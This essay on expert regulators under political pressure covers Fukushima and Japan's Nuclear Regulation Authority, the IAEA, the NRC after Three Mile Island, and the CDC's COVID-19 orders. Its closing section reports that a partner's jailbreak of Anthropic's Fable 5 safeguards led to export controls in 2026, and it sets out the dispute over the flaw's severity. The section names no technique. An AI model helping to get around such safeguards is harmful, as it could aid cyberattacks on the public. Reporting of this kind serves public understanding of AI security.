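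NAIIC doubted that Kan had prevented a full withdrawal. It found no sign that plant managers had considered one or that the head office had decided on one, and TEPCO's evacuation plan kept emergency staff on site. It blamed the misunderstanding mainly on TEPCO's habit of deferring to the government and avoiding responsibility, and cited Shimizu's unclear reporting as an example. A third inquiry, by the private Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation, credited Kan with stopping the company from leaving. Later that morning about 650 workers moved to a neighbouring plant while about 70 stayed. This fits NAIIC's account but does not prove it, because Kan had already refused to allow a withdrawal.

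NAIIC also makes the less familiar criticism that Kan's office was too occupied with the reactors to plan how to protect residents if everyone had to leave the plant. Conditions were so bad that this might have become necessary whatever Kan ordered.

After confronting Shimizu, Kan set up a joint government and TEPCO headquarters in the company's offices. NAIIC called this "unfathomable" and noted that the new body had no legal authority. The Investigation Committee found that it greatly improved the government's information, largely because officials could now see the video link. That finding is persuasive, but it supports better information rather than political command. A video terminal at NISA's emergency centre on the first day might have achieved much the same, and the committee found that nobody there had thought to ask for one.

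### Evacuating the residents

The government was responsible for ordering evacuations, but Kan's group did so without the experts it needed. Under the emergency plans, the local headquarters should have drafted the orders, with NISA as the fallback. When neither did so in time, Kan's group set the zones itself. It expanded the radius from three kilometres to ten and then twenty in about a day, so some people had to move several times. The government's orders displaced 146,520 residents, and NAIIC reports that 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died that month from complications of the evacuation.

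The education ministry ran a computer system, SPEEDI, for predicting where radiation would spread. Nobody invited the ministry's senior officials to the fifth floor, and SPEEDI did not come up in the discussions there. The inquiries disagree about whether this mattered. The system normally needed data on how much radioactive material the plant was releasing, which the accident had cut off. NAIIC considered the predictions too unreliable without this data for drawing evacuation zones. The Investigation Committee thought that predictions from an assumed release could still have helped towns choose when to leave and in which direction. Since some residents fled into heavily contaminated areas, even a rough forecast of where the wind would carry the radiation would probably have helped.

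### The law of 2012

In June 2012 the Diet abolished NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which began work that September. One purpose of the establishing act was to end the problems of having one organisation both promote and regulate nuclear power (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012, English text). The NRA comes under the environment ministry, but its chairman and four commissioners "shall exercise their authority independently".

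The prime minister appoints the commissioners of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet. He can dismiss them only on specified grounds. If the ground is misconduct or incapacity, he must hear the NRA's opinion and obtain the consent of both houses. Nobody who works for a nuclear operator may serve. NAIIC, the Diet's commission on the Fukushima accident, had wanted the Diet to make the final selection, so the new law left the prime minister with somewhat more influence than the commission recommended.

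Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda used an exception to appoint the first chairman and commissioners without the Diet's prior consent, partly on the ground that the nuclear emergency was still in force. The Diet approved them early the next year.

Parliament also amended the emergency act of 1999. The opposition Liberal Democrats, with Kan's conduct in mind, had insisted on limiting the prime minister's powers. Article 20 still lets the prime minister give necessary instructions to ministries, local governments and nuclear operators. But in the Japanese text published by Japanese Law Translation, the article excludes matters that the NRA should judge "solely" on technical and specialist knowledge to keep nuclear facilities safe. The exclusion rolled back a power that the prime minister's office had taken during the crisis.

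The word "solely" limits which decisions the prime minister loses. The NRA and the operator would presumably decide how to cool a reactor, so a prime minister could no longer order them to stop pumping seawater. He would still decide whether to evacuate a town, since that involves much more than engineering. A decision to keep workers at a failing plant is harder to classify, because it requires weighing their lives against the safety of everyone nearby. Kan's refusal to let TEPCO leave, the one intervention for which some people praise him, would probably still be lawful. Article 20 does not name anyone to settle a dispute over classification, and a court could hardly do it within hours.

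The act that created the NRA also lets its chairman act alone on emergency matters if there is no time for a meeting or too few commissioners can attend. He can confirm that a nuclear emergency exists, report it to the prime minister and submit draft instructions, and he must report what he did to the next meeting. The prime minister still declares the emergency, but now receives the request from an independent technical body instead of a ministry with a stake in nuclear power.

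### How independence has held up to 2026

The NRA has been stricter with operators than NISA ever was. In 2020 a reactor at the Sendai plant had to shut down because its owner had missed the deadline for building backup facilities against terrorist attacks. From 2021 to 2023 the NRA barred TEPCO from running its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, over security failures. In 2024 it rejected a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

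Political pressure has been more successful on general rules. In 2022 the government of Fumio Kishida decided to let reactors run beyond the existing limit of 60 years by not counting time spent offline. The plan moved the limit from the law that the NRA enforces to one under METI's control. In February 2023 the NRA approved the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that the change did not make plants safer and rested on no new scientific finding. Two commissioners who voted for it also complained that the government's timetable had rushed them. By then it was known that NRA staff had held unannounced meetings with METI officials about the change before the commissioners discussed it. The NRA argued that the length of operation was a matter of energy policy and that it would keep inspecting old reactors. That distinction is reasonable, but an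 independent regulator should not have to vote by a ministry's deadline.

The NRA faced a milder test in 2026, when it considered giving operators more time to build the backup facilities. Operators have had five years from the approval of the main plant's construction plans. Under a proposal by the NRA's secretariat, 原子力規制庁 (2026), the five years would start only when the regulator confirms that the main plant is ready for use. The commissioners accepted the idea in April, and in June the secretariat asked them to approve draft rules for public comment. The extra time does not by itself show that politicians or companies forced the change through. Publishing a proposal for anyone to comment on is also a clear improvement on NISA's private requests for justifications.

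These cases concern licensing and safety rules in ordinary times. No prime minister has yet had to work within Article 20's limits during a new severe accident. Japan's wider crisis management also seems to have changed less than its nuclear regulator. The 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), which followed up the private inquiry, found in the foreword to its report that the response to COVID-19 again showed that the prime minister's office lacked an effective command structure.

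### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Nuclear accidents also cross borders, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has never gained the authority over them that the WHO gained over epidemics. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitoring had detected the fallout. The IAEA's member states adopted two treaties on 26 September, five months after the accident, whereas the WHO's members took two years to act after SARS.

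The Convention on Early Notification obliges a state to report an accident at once, directly or through the IAEA, if radioactive material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The Convention on Assistance lets a state ask for help, which the IAEA can coordinate, but that state normally directs the work on its territory. The conventions gave the IAEA a clearer role in passing on warnings and arranging help. However, it cannot order a reactor to shut down or residents to leave, and its Director General has no equivalent of the WHO's power to declare a public health emergency of international concern.

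The IAEA also publishes safety standards. Like WHO recommendations, these do not generally bind governments, so Japan could adopt them only in part. In 2006 its Nuclear Safety Commission began revising its emergency guidelines to match new IAEA standards. It considered adding a zone close to each plant that residents would leave as a precaution in a serious accident, but dropped the idea after talks with NISA. According to NAIIC, the commission feared alarming residents, because the authorities had always told them that nuclear power was safe. When the accident came, Kan's group had to improvise the evacuation zones.

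After Fukushima, Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, suggested that international experts carry out safety reviews at randomly chosen reactors. Several governments resisted, and the action plan that member states endorsed in September 2011 only encouraged them to host reviews. In 2015 a Swiss proposal to add stricter design rules to the main treaty on nuclear safety failed, and states settled for a non-binding declaration.

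Governments had a strong interest in hearing about each other's accidents, as they did with epidemics, but little interest in letting outsiders judge their reactors. The WHO had also used its new powers during SARS before states wrote them into law. The IAEA did not assume new powers in this way in 1986 or 2011, so its members had none to ratify afterwards.

### The United States after Three Mile Island

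The American reform of 1980 dealt with a different weakness, which was that five commissioners jointly ran the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC was already separate from any department that promoted nuclear power. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. Two days later NRC staff near Washington misinterpreted a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. The governor, Richard Thornburgh, had to decide whether to believe them, and eventually advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave.

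President Jimmy Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, to the plant as his personal representative. Denton gave the White House, the governor and the press one informed source, and Carter visited only after Denton had been there two days. The Investigation Committee later wished Kan had done something similar.

Carter also appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that it could not tell precisely what role the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners had, and that they seemed unsure themselves. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could remove.

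Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chairman more power. Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 transferred to the chairman "all the functions vested in the Commission pertaining to an emergency" at a facility that the NRC licenses or regulates. These include declaring the emergency, issuing orders and advising the authorities and the public. One expert regulator can therefore act at once, but must follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep the other commissioners informed as far as conditions allow, and give them a full report afterwards.

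The plan would not have prevented the worst confusion at Three Mile Island, which came from bad information rather than a slow vote. Its drawback became apparent in 2011. On 16 March the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress that a pool of spent fuel at Fukushima had lost its water. The same day the NRC advised Americans to stay at least 50 miles from the plant, four times the radius of Japan's evacuation zone. The pool in fact held enough water to cover the fuel. Critics in Congress later accused Jaczko of using his emergency powers over a foreign plant that the NRC did not regulate, and of failing to properly inform the other commissioners. His caution was defensible given how little reliable information was available, but a discussion among all five commissioners might have exposed how uncertain the claim about the pool was.

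### Speed and expert judgement

Japan's law of 2012 and the American plan of 1980 both let the regulator's chairman act first and answer to colleagues later. This speeds up technical decisions without handing them to a politician, but it removes the second opinion when it would be most useful. Japan's Article 20 adds protection against the prime minister, while the American plan has no such protection against the president. The American regulator's independence depends more on whether presidents respect the commissioners' terms. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a reason, although the law allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Protection from dismissal is more important when a chairman can act alone, because a president then has only one person to pressure.

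Protecting expert judgement also assumes that the experts will exercise it. Kan had reactor specialists beside him when he asked about seawater, and he intervened in a response that NISA was failing to lead. NAIIC and the Investigation Committee both blame the regulators' lack of preparation as well as his conduct. The law that created the NRA partly addresses this by requiring the commissioners to simulate different kinds of accident and to set rules in advance for how they will meet and decide. If they still can't answer a prime minister's question in the first hours, he will have little reason to trust them with the decision, despite Article 20.

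## The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in COVID-19: an expert agency's powers in political use

Japan's Article 20 keeps a prime minister out of purely technical decisions at a nuclear plant. American law gives the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) no such protection, even though the agency has stronger emergency powers than the WHO or EFSA. It can bar people from entering the country and issue rules that landlords and cruise lines must obey. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two presidents used these powers for measures that CDC specialists had opposed or Congress had not clearly authorised.

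### Two powers in a law of 1944

Both powers come from the Public Health Service Act of 1944. Section 361 lets the federal health authorities make whatever regulations they judge necessary to stop disease from entering the country or spreading between states. It lists examples such as inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of contaminated goods, followed by "other measures". Section 362 lets the authorities suspend the entry of people and goods from a foreign country for as long as they think necessary, if a disease there poses a serious danger to the United States and arrivals from that country increase the danger.

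The Act gives these powers to the Surgeon General, but they have since passed to the health secretary, who delegates them to the CDC's director. Entry bans must also follow regulations approved by the president, but an executive order assigns that approval to the health secretary. Another quarantine statute sets penalties for violations.

The director can therefore judge the danger, order measures and decide when they end. But the director reports to the health secretary, and the president can dismiss him or her at any time. A White House that wants such an order has good reason to pressure the director.

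### The border order

On 20 March 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, signed an order under section 362 that became known as Title 42, after the part of the US Code that contains the section. It let border officers expel people who arrived by land from Mexico or Canada without valid papers, often within hours and without hearing an asylum claim. Citizens, permanent residents and travellers with valid visas were exempt. The stated reason was that the virus would spread in crowded border stations.

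The idea for the order came from outside the CDC. Martin Cetron, who ran the agency's quarantine division, told the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the draft was "handed to us". He recalled that Stephen Miller, President Trump's adviser on immigration, spoke on calls about it. Cetron's team examined the available data on infections among migrants and could not support the claim that the order addressed the threat. The US already had much worse outbreaks, and border officials could have used other precautions, such as keeping migrants in small separate groups. Cetron asked to be excused from working on the order. According to *VP Pence ordered borders closed after CDC experts refused*, an Associated Press report carried by WHYY, Vice President Mike Pence then directed the agency to issue it.

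The subcommittee had a Democratic majority and published its report three weeks before the 2022 elections, so its language should be discounted somewhat. Redfield told the subcommittee that he was unaware of Miller's involvement and that people had disagreed about how to use the power. Crowded border stations were also a real risk before vaccines. Still, Cetron's account is first-hand, and Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's second-in-command, agreed that most of the evidence at the time did not support the policy.

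The Associated Press counted nearly 150,000 expulsions by October 2020. When the policy ended in May 2023, the total was about 2.8 million, most of them under President Biden. The total includes repeat expulsions, since many migrants tried to cross again.

Biden exempted children travelling alone but otherwise kept the order. On 1 April 2022 the CDC announced that the order was no longer necessary and would end on 23 May. More than 20 states sued to keep it, arguing that they would have to pay for services for the migrants who would arrive. A federal judge in Louisiana blocked the CDC from ending the order because it had not first asked for public comment, which it had also not done before imposing the order.

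Meanwhile, migrants were challenging the order in Washington. In March 2022 an appeals court ruled that the government could expel families, but not to places where they would face persecution or torture. In November a district judge struck down the whole policy as arbitrary, partly because the CDC had not properly considered less harmful alternatives. The states then asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and in December it voted five to four to keep the policy in place while it considered whether the states could join the case. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a Trump appointee, wrote in dissent that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis" and that courts should not prolong a measure designed for one emergency because politicians had failed to deal with another.

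The order ended on 11 May 2023, along with the federal public health emergency, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the order had been lawful. It had lasted just over three years. The CDC had been able to impose it within days but could not end it when it wanted to, so the order stayed in force for 13 months after the agency published its view that public health no longer required it.

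### The eviction moratorium

The CDC also used a quarantine law for a less obvious purpose, banning evictions. In March 2020 Congress had given tenants in federally supported properties 120 days of protection from eviction. When that protection ran out, Trump told the health department and the CDC to consider whether halting evictions was necessary to control the virus. In September the CDC used section 361 to ban evictions nationwide for tenants who met certain income limits and declared that they could not pay their rent. It argued that evicted people move in with relatives or into shelters, where the virus spreads more easily. Tenants still owed the rent, and landlords who broke the rule risked fines and jail.

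Congress extended the moratorium by a month, and the CDC under Biden then extended it several times, until the end of July 2021. In June the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave it in place. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast a deciding vote, wrote that the CDC had exceeded its authority, but that he voted to let the ban stand because it had only weeks left and the time would help the government distribute rent aid. He added that any further extension would need a new law.

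Congress did not pass a law extending the eviction moratorium. On 2 August the White House said that the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, and her team had found no legal authority for a new one. The next day, under pressure from Democrats in Congress, the CDC issued a new moratorium anyway, for counties with high rates of infection. Biden acknowledged that most of the legal scholars consulted thought it unlikely to survive in court, but said that the time taken by litigation would at least allow tenants to receive aid.

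The Supreme Court ended the new moratorium on 26 August, by six votes to three, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The majority gave two main reasons in an unsigned opinion. The first was that evictions are too indirectly linked to the spread of disease to fall under the general power in section 361, which the majority interpreted in light of the examples that follow it. Fumigating a building or destroying infected goods acts on the disease directly, while an eviction affects it only if the tenant moves to another state while infected, or moves elsewhere and infects people who then go to another state.

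The Court also reasoned that even if the text were ambiguous, Congress must speak clearly when it gives an agency powers of vast "economic and political significance". The moratorium covered at least 80 per cent of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, and intruded on landlord and tenant law, which is normally left to the states. The majority saw no limit to the government's reading of the law. If the CDC could ban evictions because moving house spreads disease, it could presumably require free grocery deliveries to keep sick people at home.

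Justice Stephen Breyer replied for the dissenters that the Act allows other measures the authorities judge necessary, and that Congress seemed to accept this reading when it extended the first moratorium. He also thought the Court should not stop a health measure on an emergency application while cases were rising. The extension gives his reading some support, but it lasted only one month and Congress later declined to renew it. The majority's objection to an unlimited power seems the stronger argument, particularly since the White House had said that the CDC could not find the authority.

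Landlords defeated the moratorium in just under a year, while the border order lasted three times as long and ended without a final ruling. Kreuder-Sonnen's theory, which concerns international organisations, would suggest that the border order should have ended faster, since expelling asylum seekers restricts individual rights much more than delaying an eviction does. The statutes probably explain part of the difference, because section 362 expressly allows entry bans. The expelled migrants also had few political allies, and more than 20 state governments went to court to keep the policy.

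### Briefings, guidance and the weekly report

The CDC lost control of its public warnings before it issued either order. On 25 February 2020, almost four weeks after the WHO declared an emergency, Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC scientist, told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and that "disruption to everyday life may be severe". That afternoon the health secretary, Alex Azar, held another briefing and said the disease was contained. Messonnier later confirmed to the Select Subcommittee that her warning had angered Trump. On 26 February the White House required the vice president's office to approve media requests about the virus. The CDC held 17 telephone briefings in January and February, then none until mid-June.

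White House officials also rewrote the CDC's guidance. In May 2020, CDC staff posted advice for churches that the White House had not cleared, and the following night they had to replace it with a White House version that left out face coverings, online services and limits on choirs. Jay Butler, who was managing the CDC's response, wrote to his team that he could see no public health reason for the change. In August, at the urging of White House adviser Scott Atlas, the CDC stopped recommending tests for everyone who had been in close contact with an infected person. It reversed this in September after protests from public health experts. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, said the August change had sharply reduced testing. Infections had been falling since late July, which may explain part of the drop in testing.

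The CDC publishes new findings for doctors and health departments in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. According to the subcommittee, political appointees in the federal health department also tried to alter or suppress at least 19 scientific reports, most of them for this publication, and succeeded in changing or delaying at least five. One described a surge in prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted against COVID-19. The CDC had planned to publish it on 30 June but did not do so until 4 September. Paul Alexander, an adviser in the department, demanded by email that the CDC publish nothing in the weekly report until he had read and agreed with it. An editor testified that her superior told her to delete the email and that she understood the instruction to come from Redfield. Her superior and Redfield both denied this. The CDC resisted many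 of the appointees' demands and continued to publish the weekly report.

Some of the evidence comes from sources other than Democratic politicians. Redfield, whom Trump had appointed, told the subcommittee that officials had "compromised" the agency's guidance on several occasions. *Clyburn Responds to CDC Review Confirming Trump Administration Undermined Guidance* (2021), a statement by the subcommittee's chairman, reports that the CDC's own review that year identified guidance its staff had not primarily written.

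The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Scientific Integrity* (2022) that the CDC and three other health bodies had no procedure for reporting political interference. It identified no formal internal complaints about such interference from 2010 to 2021. Employees told the auditors that they had seen what looked like interference but did not report it because they feared retaliation or did not know how. In October 2024 the CDC adopted a policy that defines and prohibits political interference. The department then offered optional training, which 131 CDC employees had taken by March 2025. An integrity officer inside the agency can look into a complaint but is unlikely to be able to restrain a health secretary.

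### The case for political control

A defender of the White House could accept all of this and still argue that elected officials should have the last word. Closing churches or stopping cruise ships restricts people's liberty and costs them money, and voters cannot remove an epidemiologist who gets the balance wrong. The EU court made much the same point in the *Pfizer* case, holding that expert opinions do not bind politicians. The CDC also made serious mistakes. In 2023, the health department's inspector general found that weak internal controls had contributed to the failure of the agency's first COVID-19 test kits.

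The CDC was subject to outside influence under presidents of both parties. Emails published in 2021 showed that under Biden it had adopted wording from the American Federation of Teachers, a union, in its guidance on reopening schools. Experts the GAO convened for a later report objected to political influence on health agencies only when it damaged the integrity of the scientific process or distorted the science behind a decision.

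The argument for democratic control is persuasive when an official overrules experts openly. In September 2021 the CDC's vaccine advisers voted nine to six against recommending booster shots for people whose jobs exposed them to the virus. Walensky recommended the boosters anyway, under her own name, and explained why, so anyone who disagreed could compare her reasons with the committee's. The Trump White House was less open in the summer of 2020, when it blocked a CDC order requiring masks on public transport. Cetron said he never received a specific reason. The day after he took office, Biden told agencies to require masks, and voters could see who was responsible. A federal judge struck down the resulting CDC order in April 2022.

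Political control is much harder to defend when officials act in the experts' name. The border order rested legally on the CDC's finding that migrants posed a serious danger to health. If the White House supplies that finding, section 362 is no longer a check on whether the danger is real. Voters can't hold politicians responsible for a decision that appears to come from scientists. Trump could suspend the entry of foreigners under his own power, and had done so openly in January 2020 for travellers from China. But courts had recently refused to let him cut off asylum claims at the Mexican border by proclamation, so a CDC order was more useful to him there.

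Pence's handling of cruise ships falls between the two. Redfield wanted to extend the CDC's ban on sailing until March 2021, and told the subcommittee that Pence had decided against it after lobbying by the industry. Redfield then proposed letting ships return once they had completed a series of safety steps, and was prepared to lose his job over it. The compromise was reasonable, and weighing jobs against infections was a proper task for a vice president, but Pence would have done better to announce and defend the decision himself.

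### Changing who the experts are

A politician who appoints new experts no longer has to overrule the old ones or act in their name. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices and chose replacements. The committee has advised on American vaccine policy since 1964, and insurers and some states base coverage on its recommendations (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). Kennedy called the old members a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", although they had disclosed their conflicts of interest in detail.

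In August 2025 the administration removed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, after 29 days. CBS News' *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026) reports that she later told senators Kennedy had wanted her to approve the new committee's recommendations in advance and to dismiss career scientists, which he disputed. Officials said she was not aligned with the president's agenda, according to WSB-TV's *New CDC director confirmed by Senate*. Monarez was the first director to go through Senate confirmation, which Congress had recently required for the post. The new law did not limit the president's power to dismiss a confirmed director.

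In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children, without consulting even Kennedy's own committee. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued, and on 16 March Judge Brian Murphy suspended the new schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and the committee's votes. yourlocalepidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, a newsletter critical of Kennedy, gives three grounds for his ruling. Murphy found that the government had bypassed a committee whose recommendations have legal consequences under several federal laws, and that the new committee lacked the fair balance that the law on advisory bodies requires. He also found that the government had given no adequate reason for abandoning its usual process.

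*US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy* (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026) reports that government lawyers called the committee "purely advisory". This describes its formal powers accurately but understates its practical authority, because its advice affects what insurers pay for. Murphy also found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines.

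Kennedy's side has two better arguments. Malone and Malone, in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, point out that Biden's environment secretary replaced the members of two scientific panels in 2021 and that a court upheld the change. Robert Malone is one of the suspended members, but the precedent is real, and it supports a new government's right to replace all its advisers at once. It does not settle how little relevant expertise the replacements may have. The other argument comes from *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, decided in June 2025. The Supreme Court upheld a different panel, whose recommendations insurers must cover, because the health secretary could remove its members and review their recommendations. On that view, a politician must oversee any expert body that has real power over other people.

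The government's appeal reached a court in Boston on 6 October 2026. *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that one judge said he could not tell what authority Murphy had relied on. According to Malone and Malone in *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, the difficulty is that the provision under discussion lets a court postpone an agency's action, but these appointments had already taken effect. The judges did not rule that day. The committee had not met since December 2025, according to tdefender's *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers*, a report from a campaign group that Kennedy once chaired. Murphy's order stopped the new members from acting but did not bring back the old ones, which left the CDC without a working panel.

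The Senate had more influence when it had a vacancy to fill. It confirmed Erica Schwartz, a former deputy surgeon general, as director on 5 August 2026 by 51 votes to 44. *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC's first official director in a year* (Owermohle and Dillinger, 2026) reports that the health department edited a claim about vaccines and autism on the CDC's website, apparently to secure a committee vote. According to NPR's *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC director, filling a leadership vacuum* (2026), Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican doctor who chairs that committee, had pressed for the claim's removal, and Bernie Sanders, its senior opposition member, doubted that Schwartz would stand up to Kennedy. Cassidy's bargain worked because the administration needed his vote. The Senate has no comparable leverage over Kennedy if he and Schwartz fall out.

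### Title 42 and Ebola in 2026

Because the Supreme Court never ruled on the border order, section 362 remained available. On 18 May 2026, the day after the WHO declared an emergency over Ebola, the CDC used it to bar most foreigners who had been in Uganda, South Sudan or the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the preceding three weeks. The order had an initial term of 30 days, according to National Law Review's *Title 42 Returns* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Ebola Travel Ban Invoked for First Time Since COVID* reports that it was signed by Jay Bhattacharya, the head of the National Institutes of Health, who was also temporarily running the CDC. Four days later the WHO asked governments not to refuse entry to travellers from the affected states.

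The Ebola order is easier to defend than the 2020 border order. Its three-week limit matches the virus's maximum incubation period, and the United States had no existing Ebola epidemic. However, it exempts American citizens, who face only extra screening even though they can carry the virus as easily as anyone else. It has also lasted well beyond its first month. *Federal Register Watch* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, counted a fifth renewal by mid-October, and later that month CDC's *Order* (2026) added a requirement that air passengers make a written declaration about travel to the Congo. The monthly deadline at least forces a named official to decide again whether the ban is necessary. From May 2020, the border order had no end date, and the agency that had signed it under pressure only reviewed it periodically.

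## The United States in June 2026: export controls on two Anthropic models and the sidelining of the AI institute

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department has its own technical body for judging such models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but did not need CAISI's signature to issue the order. In 2020, by contrast, the White House needed a CDC director to sign its border order.

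### An order for voluntary testing

That spring Anthropic had built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Such a model helps attackers as well as defenders, so in April the company gave access only to a limited group of organisations that would use it to look for flaws.

Until then the Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone. In early May, CAISI agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change of approach and says CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

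An executive order was supposed to follow later that month. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump abruptly postponed a draft nearly identical to the order he later signed, after the White House had invited AI executives to the signing. The earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), by the Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, helped to stop it. Sacks dropped his opposition when the review period fell to 30 days.

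Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave three bodies 60 days to design a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The same section states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

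The three bodies had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which contains CAISI, but the order does not mention CAISI. The omission was strange because people in the field widely think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports. CISA, by contrast, had lost a third of its staff under Trump, and the Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury knows enough to lead on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites unnamed Wall Street Journal sources who said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

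### From launch to shutdown in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, reportedly told the government that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was the first official to hear of the problem, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, called a meeting at the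 White House. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* takes these details from Axios.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* (2026) relays a Politico report that officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Sacks said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had no earlier indication that the government considered exporting Fable 5 a national security threat, and that the Commerce Department then gave it 90 minutes. Both accounts could be true if officials had discussed the flaw without mentioning export law.

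The formal letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its older ones running. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that this left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

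### How serious was the flaw?

Sacks gave the government's side publicly, saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic would neither fix it nor take the model down. Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

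Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other companies' public models could find without a jailbreak. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fuller account, reports that the company tested eight other models on the most worrying example, in which Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, and that all eight succeeded, including much weaker models. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop new releases across the industry.

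The dispute depends on what the jailbreak made possible. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). By that reasoning, the flaw was dangerous only if it gave the public Mythos's hacking abilities, and Anthropic's comparison suggests that it did not. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but it named the models it had tested, while the government published no technical evidence.

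Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

CAISI was the obvious body to tell the public who was right. But on the day of the launch, the Wall Street Journal had reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so its opinion is known only through other people. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". An unnamed US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and insisted on more. Both statements can be true, because safeguards can be very good overall and still have a weakness that needs fixing, but each source reported only the part that suited it.

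### How an export licence became a recall

American export controls cover technology as well as goods. They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

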